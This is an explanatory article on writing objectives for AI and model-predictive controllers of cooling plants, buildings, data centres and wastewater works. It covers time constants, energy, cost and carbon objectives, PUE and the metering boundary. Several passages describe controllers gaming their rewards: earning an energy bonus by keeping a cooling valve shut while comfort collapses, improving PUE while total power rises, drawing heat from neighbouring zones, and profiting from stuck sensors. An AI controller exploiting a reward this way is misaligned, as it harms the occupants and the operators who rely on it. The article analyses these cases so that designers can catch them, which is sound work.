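# Specifying objectives for AI controllers of cooling plants, buildings, water systems and power grids

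## How slow physical plants are controlled today

Automatic controllers run most large buildings, water works and power grids. They open valves, change pump speeds and start and stop machines so that rooms stay comfortable, treated water is clean and power lines stay within their ratings. Most follow rules that an engineer wrote by hand. Since the mid-2000s researchers, and later companies such as Google, have also put AI controllers on real equipment. These programs work out settings from data or from a model of the plant (the building, grid or other physical system being controlled), usually to save energy or money. Someone has to specify the program's objective, meaning what it should minimise, over what period and within which limits. This is harder to get right because these plants take anything from minutes to months to respond, so a bad objective may not come to light quickly.

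### From outside air to a cooled room

On a warm day, a large office building takes in heat from sunlight, outside air, people, lamps and computers, and its cooling system has to move that heat back outdoors. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a refrigeration machine called a chiller moves heat from a chilled-water loop to a condenser-water loop. Pumps circulate the condenser water between the chiller and outdoor cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. The chilled water, at perhaps 42 °F (about 6 °C), flows to air handlers around the building, where room air passes over coils filled with it. The air returns to the rooms cooler and drier, and the warmed water goes back to the chiller. When the weather is cold enough, some plants can turn off the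 refrigeration and cool the water with the towers alone.

The parts trade off against each other. Running the towers harder uses more electricity, but it gives the chiller colder water to push heat into, so the chiller uses less. The parts also respond at very different speeds. Water flow reaches a new target within about five minutes, while the order in which the chillers take turns can change only every few weeks. Scale and dirt build up on the heat exchangers over months to years, and then efficiency jumps when someone cleans them.

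Engineers describe how fast a simple plant responds by its time constant, τ. After a lasting change in its input, the plant moves towards its new level, quickly at first and then ever more slowly, completing a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the change by time t. It completes 63.2 percent of the change after one time constant and 95 percent after three. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review of controllers for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), defines the time constant by the 63.2 percent figure. *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives* (Dierking, Khabbazi and colleagues, 2026) uses a time constant of 8.96 hours for houses, an average over more than 2,000 homes, so a house whose heating fails at midnight is still getting colder at breakfast.

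A wastewater treatment works is slower, because microbes do the cleaning. They turn ammonia into nitrate and the nitrate into nitrogen gas (*Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities*, 2025). They need air for some of this and an absence of air for the rest. *Benchmark Simulation Model no. 1 (BSM1)* (Alex, Benedetti and colleagues, 2008) defines a standard simulated works for comparing controllers. Its water stays for 14.4 hours and its microbes for about nine days, and its time constants run from a few minutes to several days. Before any test, the simulated plant runs for 100 days on constant inflow, because it needs about ten of those nine-day periods to settle. Inflow to a real works varies on every timescale from a fraction of an hour to months, and Olsson (2007), in *Automation Development in Water and Wastewater Systems*,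 observes that the plant is hardly ever in a steady state.

A reservoir accumulates the difference between inflow and outflow, so its level has no natural resting point. If inflow exceeds outflow by 20 cubic metres a second, the reservoir takes 58 days to gain 100 million cubic metres, and water released in spring is not available in August. The tanks in a town's supply network behave the same way on a smaller scale. For these tanks, *Cooperative Control in Production and Logistics* (2015) describes planning 24 hours ahead, in hourly steps for the flows and five-minute steps for the chlorine.

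The transmission grid, which carries power between regions at high voltage, differs from the other systems because its operators have to manage both very fast and slow changes. When a line trips, its power shifts to other lines almost instantly, but an overloaded conductor takes minutes to heat up and sag, and a large power station can take hours to start.

### The layers of control

At the lowest level of control, fast automatic feedback loops each hold one measurement at a target, called the setpoint. A proportional controller, for example, opens a valve in proportion to how far the temperature is from its setpoint. This alone leaves a standing error, so most loops add an integral term, which keeps growing until the error is gone. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report that most HVAC loops use at least this combination, called PI control. In a treatment works, similar loops control flows,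 levels and pressures, and a standard one adjusts the air supply to keep dissolved oxygen at its setpoint. A loop that holds its setpoint tightly can still be wasteful if the setpoint is poorly chosen.

The setpoints come from the layer above, which in most plants is a set of hand-written rules that cooling engineers call the sequence of operations. These rules determine, for example, when to start another chiller and how cold to make the water. They can be very simple. One hotel in the HVAC review ran its chillers, pumps and towers on fixed schedules and at fixed temperatures, regardless of the sensor readings. Better rules are hard to write because there are so many possible combinations of setpoints, and the best one changes with the weather, the load and the condition of the machines.

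Operators change setpoints, take equipment out of service and overrule the automation when something is wrong, often using evidence that no sensor provides. *Instrumentation, control and automation in wastewater* (Olsson, Carlsson and colleagues, 2014) points out that treatment-works staff diagnose trouble with settling and aeration partly by sight, smell and hearing.

A supervisory AI controller usually takes over the middle layer, reading the sensors and writing setpoints for the loops beneath to carry out. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, counted 206 tests of advanced controllers in real buildings and laboratories, of which 148 (72 percent) had this form. The rest acted directly on valves, dampers or compressors, as does the hotel controller that Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026),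 in *From Data to Valves*, are developing. A supervisory controller's mistakes are less likely to do harm because the old loops and safety checks stay in place. However, the plant it controls then includes everything beneath it. During the trials by Luo and colleagues, engineers several times changed the software that passed commands to the equipment, and each change altered what a given setpoint did.

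### States, actions and rewards

Many of these controllers use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program improves its control rule from the rewards that follow its actions. In the chiller trials, the state, a description of the plant at one moment, was a list of 50 values such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on. The action was a list of 12 setpoints and on/off commands. The reward was the negative of the energy the chiller plant used in the next five minutes, so using less energy gave a higher reward. A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action.

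One step's reward is a poor guide in a plant where actions have long effects, so the policy has to maximise the return, which adds up the rewards to come:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to just under 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Ali and colleagues use a γ of 0.98 with five-minute steps, so a reward three hours away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. The learning algorithm uses recorded experience to estimate the return that tends to follow each action in each state, and shifts the policy towards the actions with higher estimates.

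### Planning with a model

Model predictive control (MPC) reaches its setpoints by planning with an explicit model of the plant. At each step, it searches for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that stays within the limits over the planning window. It applies only the first action, then takes new measurements and forecasts and plans again. In *Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control*, Pritoni, Kim and colleagues compare it to satellite navigation that recalculates the route as traffic changes. Most field-tested versions planned between two and 24 hours ahead.

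A single heated room shows how this works. In the simplest model that Dierking and colleagues use, heat leaks out through one thermal resistance R, and the room stores heat in one lump. If we leave out sunshine and body heat, then over an hour

next temperature = a × current temperature + (1 − a) × (outdoor temperature + R × heating power),

where a = e^(−1/τ), or 0.894 for their time constant of 8.96 hours. Suppose it is 5 °C outside, R is 5 °C per kilowatt (a round figure for the example), the room is at 20 °C and must not fall below that, and electricity becomes dearer at 7:00. Holding 20 °C takes 3 kilowatts, so 6 kilowatt-hours between 6:00 and 8:00. Preheating instead puts 6.35 kilowatt-hours into the room before 7:00, which warms it to 21.8 °C, and then the heating goes off and the room drifts back to 20 °C by 8:00. Preheating uses about 6 percent more energy. It is nevertheless cheaper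 whenever the later price is more than 12 percent above the earlier one.

With the same model and forecasts, a controller will preheat this room if it minimises cost but not if it minimises energy. If the 7:00 forecast is for sun, the controller accounts for that in its next plan. The model can be crude. In a simulated week of house cooling under time-of-day prices, a controller whose model had little more than a time constant and a limit on how fast the temperature could change saved $2.03, compared with $2.35 for one with perfect knowledge of the house and the weather.

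### What slowness does to an objective

RL and MPC both optimise the objective as written, and the person who wrote it learns what behaviour it produces by watching the plant. Ali and colleagues, for example, considered a bonus for using less energy than a threshold, but set it to zero because the controller could have earned it by keeping a cooling valve closed while comfort collapsed. Hotel guests would report that mistake within hours. A comparable mistake in a treatment works, such as a reward that leads the controller to starve the slower-growing microbes of air, might look like a saving for days before the ammonia readings rose.

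By then the weather and the demand have changed too. A cooling plant uses more energy on a hot day with a full building whichever controller is running, so an engineer learns very little by comparing last week's bill with this week's. The chiller trials therefore had to alternate daily between the AI and the existing rules. Treatment works have the same problem, and Alex and colleagues complain that it is hard to attribute a reported improvement to the control strategy because conditions before the change are often poorly characterised.

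There is also little data to average over. With a five-minute step, a single plant gives about 300 samples a day. Luo and colleagues had around 10,000 examples from a month of operation, and the facility manager expected the AI to match the old rules within a few weeks. The number of independent trials is far smaller, since neighbouring samples share the same weather, load and, mostly, setpoints. Data from the old rules were especially limited because the rules had repeated many of the same actions. Models trained on those data often predicted energy use from the state alone, so their predictions looked good but were useless for choosing between setpoints. A treatment works allows even fewer trials. If a change to the microbe population takes 90 days to settle, a year has room for four, each in a different season.

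Early actions limit later ones, which is probably what makes the objective awkward to write. A controller can cut this hour's energy use by letting the building warm up, but the building will then need more cooling in the evening. A reservoir operator can meet every target in spring and have no water left for August. Chillers have to share their running hours over several weeks, so starting one today uses up part of its allowance. Luo and colleagues did not let the AI choose the chillers' running order because its timescale was so different from that of the other actions. A score for a single hour therefore cannot show whether the plant was run well in that hour. That depends on the state in which the plant was left, which the objective has to value somehow, and on how far ahead the objective counts.

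### How many controllers have reached real plants

Most of this work has been tested only in simulation. The 2026 review by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues reports that only 11 percent of RL studies for buildings had reached a real building. That figure comes from Wang and Hong's 2020 review of 77 studies, so it amounts to eight or nine cases.

Khabbazi and colleagues made a fuller count, finding 2,892 papers on MPC and RL for building heating and cooling. Of these, 104 (about 4 percent) report field demonstrations. RL accounts for 14 of those papers and 23 of their 206 tests. The field demonstrations include 45 tests that took place in laboratories. All the RL controllers were first trained in a simulator. The count leaves out white papers and technical reports, so it may well miss commercial installations that nobody wrote up for a journal. It also doesn't cover how many controllers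 stayed in service after the experiment ended.

MPC has been used in the field for longer, but it is also still uncommon in the market after three decades of research. Pritoni and colleagues, who ran four field projects in California, attribute this largely to labour, because each building needs its own model and tuning, and what they call a "PhD-in-the-loop".

Outside buildings, the evidence is thinner, and nobody seems to have made a comparable count. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) finds very few real deployments in its field. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports that most RL studies in areas such as building automation and river flow regulation stop at simulation, and cites surveys covering power grids that call real deployment a major challenge. The hotel controller in *From Data to Valves* was built for production,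 but as of November 2026 it was running on 104 units in shadow mode, in which the software logs its commands without carrying them out, and it had no measured savings.

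## Choosing the quantity to optimise and where it is measured

An objective needs a quantity to minimise, such as energy, money or carbon emissions. It also needs a measurement boundary, because a meter on one machine, room or building doesn't measure what happens elsewhere. A poor choice of either can reward the controller for making the plant perform worse.

### Energy, money and carbon

For heating and cooling, all three quantities fit one formula. Dierking and colleagues multiply the heat supplied in each hour by a weight and add up the results:

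objective = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + w₃q₃ + …

Here qₖ is the heat that the equipment supplies when heating or removes when cooling in hour k, and η is the heat it moves per unit of electricity. The sum is the electricity used if the weight is 1/η, the electricity bill if the weight is price/η, and the carbon emissions if the weight is the grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour divided by η.

The three objectives lead to the same actions if price and emissions stay constant all day, but to different ones when price and emissions change differently. The room from the previous section can either hold 20 °C throughout or preheat before 7:00. Suppose it has a plain electric heater, so η is 1. At 7:00 the price rises from 10 to 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, while solar power coming onto the grid cuts emissions from 0.4 to 0.3 kg per kilowatt-hour.

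| | Hold 20 °C | Preheat |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 6.00 kWh | 6.35 kWh |
| Cost | 75 cents | 63.5 cents |
| Carbon | 2.10 kg | 2.54 kg |

Preheating does better than holding steady only on the bill. A combined objective adds a carbon price to the electricity price. Since preheating saves 11.5 cents and emits an extra 0.44 kg, a controller minimising this total would switch to holding steady once carbon cost more than about $260 a tonne. Someone has to choose the carbon price. *How much can we save?* (Rao, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) uses a US government figure of $140 a ton as a benchmark, and at that price the controller would still preheat.

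How much the objectives diverge depends on the grid, the season and the tariff. Rao and colleagues calculated the most that a flexible electricity user could save by shifting when it uses power. With Californian data for July 2023 and a retail tariff, achieving the largest possible cut in emissions was expensive, but achieving 90 percent of that cut raised the bill by only 20 percent. For batch computing jobs, *Quantifying the Carbon Reduction of DAG Workloads* (2025) reports that schedules chosen to save energy cut emissions by about 30 percent, while schedules chosen to save carbon cut them by about 50 percent. Energy was a usable stand-in for carbon for these jobs, but optimising for it missed a good part of the available reduction.

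A controller that minimises cost has to account for how the bill is calculated, even though monthly bills make money look like the easiest of these quantities to measure. In the simulated week of house cooling by Dierking and colleagues, a controller that used the time-of-day prices and the house's time constant saved $2.03. An even simpler controller, which assumed a constant price and used no time constant, saved only $0.56. Under a flat price, the two did equally well.

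Many commercial tariffs also include a demand charge, a fee based on the highest power drawn at any time in the month. In one of the Californian cases, Rao and colleagues found that a plant running only a quarter of the time had a higher electricity bill than one running steadily, because using the same energy in fewer hours raised its peak power. Fixed hourly weights cannot represent this fee because it depends on a maximum rather than a sum. A controller that minimises the hourly cost of energy can therefore increase the total bill.

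Carbon emissions are harder to optimise because no meter at the plant measures them. The controller has to multiply the plant's electricity use by an emissions figure for the grid. The most widely available figure is the average, which is total emissions divided by total consumption. But a change in demand affects only the power stations that adjust their output in response, which economists call marginal.

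*Can Carbon-Aware Electric Load Shifting Reduce Emissions?* (Jiang, Huber and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference between average emissions and the emissions avoided by saving power, using three generators that together meet a demand of 48 megawatts. When the cheapest generator is the dirtiest, average emissions are about 0.8 tons per megawatt-hour. But that generator keeps running at full output when demand falls, so each megawatt-hour saved avoids only about half a ton. When the cheapest generator is the cleanest and the most expensive is the dirtiest, the average is about 0.4 tons, but each megawatt-hour saved avoids a full ton. A controller guided by the average would put more effort into saving power in the first case, where each megawatt-hour saved avoids about half as many tons of emissions.

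The marginal emissions figure is better in principle for deciding when to run a machine. Companies commonly use the average figure in their carbon accounts, so a controller could lower a company's reported emissions while raising the grid's.

### Efficiency ratios

Data centres usually report their efficiency as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the power that goes to the computing equipment. The ideal value is 1. A ratio is appealing as an objective because it partly accounts for workload, as a busy day raises both numbers.

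Suppose that computing draws 1,000 kilowatts and cooling draws 200, and that a controller lets the air in the hall get warmer. Cooling falls by 30 kilowatts, but the small fans inside the servers speed up and use 40 kilowatts more. The meter for computing power normally includes those fans. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026), for example, measures computing electricity where it leaves the backup power supply, upstream of the server fans. The ratio therefore changes as follows:

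before: (1,000 + 200) / 1,000 = 1.20

after: (1,040 + 170) / 1,040 = 1.16

The score has improved, while total power has gone up from 1,200 to 1,210 kilowatts.

If cooling is the only overhead, PUE is 1 plus cooling power divided by computing power, so it improves whenever computing power grows proportionally faster than cooling power. In this example, the extra 40 kilowatts of fan power would have improved PUE even if cooling power had risen, as long as it rose by less than 8 kilowatts. Leaving idle servers switched on can improve PUE in the same way.

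ENERGY STAR's *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use* gives a more extreme example, in which an operator raises the inlet air from 79 to 84 °F (about 26 to 29 °C). Cooling energy falls by 10 percent and computing energy rises by 20 percent, so the site's total energy use rises by 8 percent. If the site has no other loads, those percentages imply that its PUE improved from 1.67 to 1.50 even though it used more energy. The figures are illustrative, not measured. The accompanying guidance is to keep inlet air within the recommended range, which has an upper limit of about 27 °C.

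Liquid cooling takes over much of the server fans' work, but warmer coolant still raises server power because hotter chips leak more current. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated this effect in different climates. With evaporative cooling, total energy use was lowest with coolant at 31 °C in Hong Kong and at 21 °C in San Francisco, but the cooling part of PUE kept improving above both temperatures. San Francisco's air is cool enough to provide most of the cooling without a chiller even with coolant at 21 °C, so warmer coolant saves little there and the extra server power outweighs the saving. A controller that minimised PUE in San Francisco would therefore run the coolant too warm. The result is based on measurements of current chips, and Zhang and colleagues expect that better chip cooling could shrink the effect.

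The ratio also depends on where the meters sit. Google's undated statement *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud* gives an average of 1.10 for the company's data centres and adds that narrower boundaries could have given a figure as low as 1.06. The lower figure would leave out 40 percent of the overhead without saving any energy. Conventional PUE counts only electricity, so a site can improve it by switching to cooling machines that run on heat. *Planning Waste-to-Energy-Coupled AI Data Centers Through Grade-Matched Cooling and Corridor Screening* (2026) therefore reports a second ratio that counts the delivered heat as an input.

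Minimising total power, including the servers' power, avoids most of these faults. It works as long as the controller cannot lower the total by reducing the amount of computing done. If it can slow or postpone jobs, the objective also has to reward completed computing work.

### Controlling a few rooms of a larger building

A similar boundary problem occurs when researchers test a new controller in a few rooms and calculate the saving from those rooms' heating energy alone. If the controller keeps its rooms cooler than before, heat flows in from the neighbouring rooms, whose heaters must replace it. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, proved a theorem that gives the size of this error.

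In the two-zone case, let α₁₀ be the heat that flows between the controlled zone and the outdoors per degree of temperature difference, and α₁₂ the same quantity for the controlled zone and its neighbour. The new controller keeps its zone x degrees cooler than the old controller did, while the neighbour's temperature stays the same.

- The controlled zone loses α₁₀x less heat to the outdoors. Its exchange with the neighbour also shifts in its favour by α₁₂x, so its heater supplies (α₁₀ + α₁₂)x less.
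- The neighbour's heater has to supply α₁₂x more.
- The building as a whole therefore saves only α₁₀x.

A researcher who meters only the controlled zone overstates the saving by α₁₂x. As a share of the true saving, the error is

α₁₂x / α₁₀x = α₁₂ / α₁₀.

The temperature cut x cancels, so the percentage error is the same whether the controller lowers the temperature a little or a lot. The error is large when the inner walls leak heat easily and the outer walls are well insulated, as in many modern offices. For a room with no outside wall, α₁₀ is zero and none of the apparent saving is real.

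Khabbazi and Kircher illustrate this with a simulated building in Indiana during five very cold days in December 2022. The new controller manages a quarter of the floor area. That zone passes 45 watts per degree of temperature difference to the outdoors and 90 to the rest of the building, so the formula predicts an error of 200 percent.

| Heating cost | Old control | New control | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
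| Controlled zone | $10.17 | $8.34 | $1.83 |
| Rest of building | $30.49 | $31.70 | −$1.21 |
| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 | $0.62 |

The apparent saving is 18 percent of the zone's heating cost. The true saving is 62 cents, about 1.5 percent of the building's heating cost, and the error is 195 percent. The simple ratio is slightly inaccurate because it assumes that the price of heat changes slowly. The full theorem covers varying prices and any number of zones by adding a term for heat that the building stores at one price and releases at another.

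The theorem assumes that heat flow is proportional to temperature difference, which is roughly true indoors, and that the objective is proportional to the heat supplied, apart from a fixed amount. The second assumption covers energy, ordinary energy costs and emissions but excludes demand charges. The theorem also assumes that the weather, occupants, and starting and ending temperatures are the same under both controllers, and that neighbouring rooms stay at their old temperatures throughout. To correct a real trial, a researcher would multiply the temperature reductions by the heat-flow coefficients, which are hard to estimate accurately. Nobody has yet checked the method in a field experiment.

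Heat flow between adjacent zones is ordinary physics, and researchers had noticed the problem it causes by the early 1990s. In 2002, one team dealt with it by extending its controller to the whole building. Later researchers seem to have forgotten the problem. Khabbazi and Kircher reviewed 80 papers on field demonstrations in commercial buildings and found that 46 described trials that controlled only part of a building. None of the 46 explicitly accounted for heat from adjacent zones when reporting savings. The size of the error in each paper is unknown, since it depends on the walls and on what the controller did, but the published savings from partial-building trials are probably too high on average.

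The choice of boundary also affects behaviour. The controller in the example minimised the cost of heating its own zone, which did not include the heat it received from neighbouring zones. An RL controller with the same meter would learn to draw heat from its neighbours because doing so would increase its reward.

### The reward of a hotel valve controller

Most real rewards combine several quantities. The hotel controller of Ali and colleagues, which decides how far to open the chilled-water valve on each air-handling or fan-coil unit, has a reward with four terms:

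reward = 0.4 × comfort + 0.6 × energy − c × valve movement − v × valve opening

The comfort term is zero while the temperature is within 0.5 °C of its target. It then falls in steps to −1 at an error of 2 °C and stays at −1 for larger errors. This floor prevents one bad reading from outweighing everything else, but a room 6 °C too warm scores the same as one 2 °C too warm. In one set of simulated runs, the temperature was more than 2 °C off target between 11 and 51 percent of the time, and during those periods the comfort term gave the learning algorithm no information about which direction was better.

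When the unit's energy use, E, is above a target, T, the energy term is −α(E − T), where α is 1.5 for most units and 2.5 for the large air handlers. The target is the fifth percentile of energy use over active periods, so a unit that is cooling will nearly always be above it. The small fan-coil units in the rooms have no energy term.

The original formula gave a bonus of β(T − E) when E was below the target T, which Ali and colleagues set to zero. With the valve shut, E is close to zero, so the weighted bonus would be about 0.6βT at every step, while the comfort penalty can never exceed 0.4. If βT is more than about 0.67, the controller's net reward is therefore positive at every step even if it never cools anything.

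The remaining terms discourage wear and waste. The movement term penalises the change in valve position since the previous step, to limit back-and-forth movement. The opening term penalises how far the valve is open, as a crude substitute for metering the chilled water. Both terms are zero while the valve stays shut.

Removing the bonus fixed the worst fault, but a shut valve may still score better than a comfortable space in some conditions, because the penalty for discomfort is capped and the penalty for energy is not. A shut valve now scores −0.4 per step at worst. An air handler that keeps its space comfortable loses 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 for each unit of energy above target, so it scores worse than a shut valve once it is more than 0.27 units over. Whether it uses that much energy on a hot afternoon depends on how the software scales the energy readings. A later section discusses how to set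 the weights for such penalties.

### Checks to run on a candidate reward

An engineer can find many of these faults with a pencil before any training starts. *DCoPilot* (2026), which uses generative AI to adapt data-centre controllers to new conditions, prints a reward function that makes a good test case. With its default weight, it amounts to

reward = 1 − |air temperature − target| / 5 − total power / 200,000,

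with the result clipped to lie between −1 and 1. Total power here includes the servers, so this reward avoids the main fault of PUE.

One test of an objective is whether good control scores better than switching the equipment off or freezing every setting. PUE fails because switching off all the cooling gives a perfect 1.00 until the servers overheat. The DCoPilot function passes in the example of a small hall with 100 kilowatts of servers and 20 of cooling, assuming the power readings are in watts. Good control earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Switching off the cooling adds 0.1, but the temperature term cancels that gain as soon as the air is half a degree off target.

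In the 1,200-kilowatt data centre from the earlier example, however, good control would score −5, which is clipped to −1. Switching off everything except the servers would also score −1. Above 400 kilowatts, every action gets the same reward, so the controller can't learn which actions are better. Anyone using the function on a larger site would first have to rescale the power term.

Listing everything that the controller's actions affect helps show what the reward leaves out. The DCoPilot function counts the servers, the room's air-conditioning units, the chiller and the chilled-water pump. It has no separate term for cooling-tower fans, which may matter a great deal. In the plant that *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) models, tower fans use 73 percent of the cooling energy. Optimising the pump flow alone saved 20.4 percent of the total, while optimising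 the flow and the supply temperature together saved 30.1 percent. The second strategy used about 50 percent more pump energy than the first, so a controller that measured only the pumps would have rejected the better strategy.

Water use is often left out of the measurement too. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, evaporative cooling consumed between 0.38 and 2.63 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing. Wetting the coolers only when the outdoor air was above 20 °C, instead of above 1 °C, cut the median by about 70 percent. An objective that counts only electricity does not reward this saving. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, found that none of 28 studies of data-centre control counted water or the carbon emitted in making the equipment. Their review relied on abstracts read by one person, so it may have missed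 some that did. They also found that studies rarely stated their boundaries, which makes the reported savings hard to compare.

A result that looks too good can be a sign that the measure leaves something out. In the flat-price test by Dierking and colleagues, the simple controllers saved $1.15, while a controller with perfect knowledge of the house and the weather saved only $1.00. No controller can beat a perfect one on the same objective within the same limits. The simple controllers had let the house stray slightly outside its comfort range, by 0.16 degree-hours over the week, which the cost figure did not count.

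**Which sensor faults could falsely raise the reward?** Designers can check each reading by working out what reward the controller would receive if the sensor stuck at its most favourable value. The hotel's energy readings were missing during the shadow trial while a meter awaited repair, so Ali and colleagues could not yet judge the controller's effect on energy. If the meter had failed by reading zero, the energy term would have registered no energy use, and the original formula would have given the full bonus at every step. The DCoPilot function relies on one air temperature. If that sensor stuck at the target, the controller would keep the full temperature reward and increase its total reward by cooling less. A working sensor can be misleading in the same way if it is near a cold-air vent while servers across the hall overheat. Comparing the sensor with the servers' own temperature readings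 would reveal both problems.

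## Rewarding outcomes that are measured late: water and wastewater treatment

An electricity meter registers a change in blower speed within seconds, but it can take days to find out whether a treatment plant has cleaned the water properly. Laboratories usually test drinking water for sewage bacteria by growing them for about a day, and the standard test for biodegradable pollution in wastewater takes five days. Many plants measure ammonia only when someone takes a sample. A controller that acts every few minutes needs a reward long before these results arrive. Its designers can reward something that responds faster, reward a prediction of the late result, or make the controller wait for the result.

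### What air does in a wastewater works

Blowers push air into the tanks where microbes clean the water. *Green AI in Industry* (Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than half of a treatment plant's electricity use to this aeration. Some microbes need the air to turn ammonia into nitrate, but the ones that remove the nitrate need conditions without air. Both groups can release nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas.

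| | Effect of more air | When the effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | Rises | Immediately |
| Dissolved oxygen | Rises | Within minutes |
| Ammonia | Falls, until almost none is left | Over hours |
| Nitrate | Rises if oxygen reaches zones that should have none | Over hours |
| Nitrous oxide | May rise or fall | Over minutes to months |
| Ammonia-eating microbes | Grow faster | Over weeks |

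If the reward counted only ammonia, the controller would run the blowers too hard. In standard models, the ammonia-eating microbes work at a rate proportional to O / (0.4 + O), where O is the dissolved oxygen in milligrams per litre. Raising O from 2 to 4 makes them only 9 percent faster but takes at least 40 percent more air, because oxygen dissolves more slowly as the water approaches saturation at about 9 milligrams per litre. Some of the extra oxygen then flows into the zones that should have none, where it stops other microbes from removing nitrate.

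If the reward counted only energy, the controller would switch the blowers off, and operators would notice within hours. A smaller cut in air is harder to detect. The benchmark plant from the first section keeps its microbes for about nine days, so it removes about 11 percent of them each day, and the ones that consume ammonia must grow at least that fast to persist. Suppose low oxygen reduces their growth to 8 percent a day. Their number falls by a fifth in the first week, which may not affect the ammonia readings if the plant has spare capacity, and by about 60 percent in a month. Machine-learning systems for treatment plants usually model physics and chemistry rather than the microbes, according to *Escaping Historical Lock-in*, so the controller may have no variable for this loss.

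It is uncertain whether reducing aeration raises or lowers nitrous oxide emissions. Roothans, Pabst and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term multi-meta-omics resolves the ecophysiological controls of seasonal N2O emissions*, studied full-scale wastewater treatment for nearly two years and identified dissolved oxygen as the most important operating variable. Ammonia-oxidizing microbes produced most of the gas through a process that low oxygen tends to encourage, so reducing aeration can increase emissions. Too much air can also increase them, because oxygen inhibits the enzyme that turns nitrous oxide into harmless nitrogen gas.

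Emissions also change with the seasons. *Estimation of countrywide N2O emissions from wastewater treatment in Switzerland* compares monitoring campaigns in which emissions typically peaked between March and May and were lowest in September or October. A controller installed in April would therefore seem to have cut emissions by autumn even if it had no effect. Changes in the microbial population may be part of the cause. *Linking seasonal N2O emissions and nitrification failures to microbial dynamics* describes 1.5 years of measurements on six parallel reactors at a Swiss treatment plant, where these changes followed the same course as the emission episodes and the failures to convert ammonia.

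### Results from French wastewater works

The largest study of AI aeration in real plants covers 164 French plants run by Veolia, from January 2022 to July 2025. Under their existing rules, the plants add air when a sensor reading crosses a fixed threshold. The AI controller, made by the French firm Purecontrol, forecasts incoming pollution and minimises electricity costs within limits on the quality of the treated water. Abitbol and colleagues compared plants that had just switched on the controller with plants that had not yet switched it on.

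Over the first ten weeks, full-time AI control cut electricity use at a treatment works by 5.4 percent and the electricity bill by 8.2 percent. The bill fell further because most of the saving came in peak-price hours. However, the AI was off 42 percent of the time after installation, so installing it reduced electricity use by only 3.0 percent.

Staff took samples for ammonium (the dissolved form of ammonia) and nitrate at least every ten days. AI control lowered ammonium by 0.29 milligrams per litre from an average of 1.73, and nitrate by 0.51 from an average of 1.97. It also raised the odds of meeting the ammonium limit by about 79 percent. These results are good evidence that the controller did not save electricity by treating the water less.

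The interruptions were not random, which weakens the evidence. Plant managers had withdrawn permission in 46 percent of the hours when the AI was off. If they tended to do this when treatment was going badly, the comparison would overstate the AI's benefit. Leaving out weeks with deliberate interruptions reduced the estimated electricity saving from 5.4 to 4.4 percent, which suggests the bias is modest for electricity. The ten-week window is also shorter than the 90 days or so that a microbial population can take to settle.

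The study's carbon figure counts only grid electricity. Full-time AI control saved 22.8 kilograms of carbon dioxide a week per works, or about 1,190 kilograms a year. Isle Utilities' *Cutting Wastewater GHGs* puts the warming effect of nitrous oxide at around 275 times that of carbon dioxide, so an extra 4.3 kilograms of nitrous oxide a year would cancel the saving. A works serving 20,000 people, about the average in the study, receives roughly 80 tonnes of nitrogen a year if each person contributes 11 grams a day. The saving would be cancelled if the new aeration pattern turned an extra 0.003 percent of that nitrogen into nitrous oxide. The new pattern could equally have cut nitrous oxide emissions, with a climate benefit far larger than the electricity saving. Without measurements of the gas, it is unknown whether AI control raised or lowered total emissions.

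A trial at the Beaurade works in Rennes added those measurements. Sensors in the aeration tanks recorded dissolved nitrous oxide, and the start-up Cobalt Water Global used the data to build a model that predicts emissions. Effluent flow, temperature and ammonium were the strongest predictors. Purecontrol's software combined these predictions with its own forecasts and issued new setpoints every minute. The utility could set the objective by choosing either an economic mode or a mode that minimised greenhouse gases.

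Isle Utilities, which organised the trial, reports an electricity saving of about 20 percent and nearly 25,000 tonnes of avoided carbon dioxide equivalent. French electricity is so low in carbon that almost all of the avoided emissions must be nitrous oxide, around 90 tonnes of it. The account gives no baseline or period for either figure, which makes the 25,000 tonnes hard to interpret because emissions vary strongly with the season.

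Simulations often predict larger savings than the 5.4 percent measured across the French works. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* (2026) quotes RLCore's chief executive as expecting, based on a simulation, to cut a new customer's power bill by 15 or 20 percent, and as saying that even 5 percent would be welcome. Plant data were not yet available. In *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility*, Yunus, Jalla and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a sludge digester on 2.7 years of simulated operation, rewarding biogas and penalising instability. The simulator let them collect years of delayed feedback, but the result depends on how well the simulator reproduces the slow biology.

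### Rewarding a fast proxy

A proxy is a quantity that responds sooner than the outcome and usually moves with it. For aeration, the usual proxy is dissolved oxygen, which a probe can measure continuously. This gives the learning algorithm thousands of rewards a week and makes it fairly easy to see which action led to which reward.

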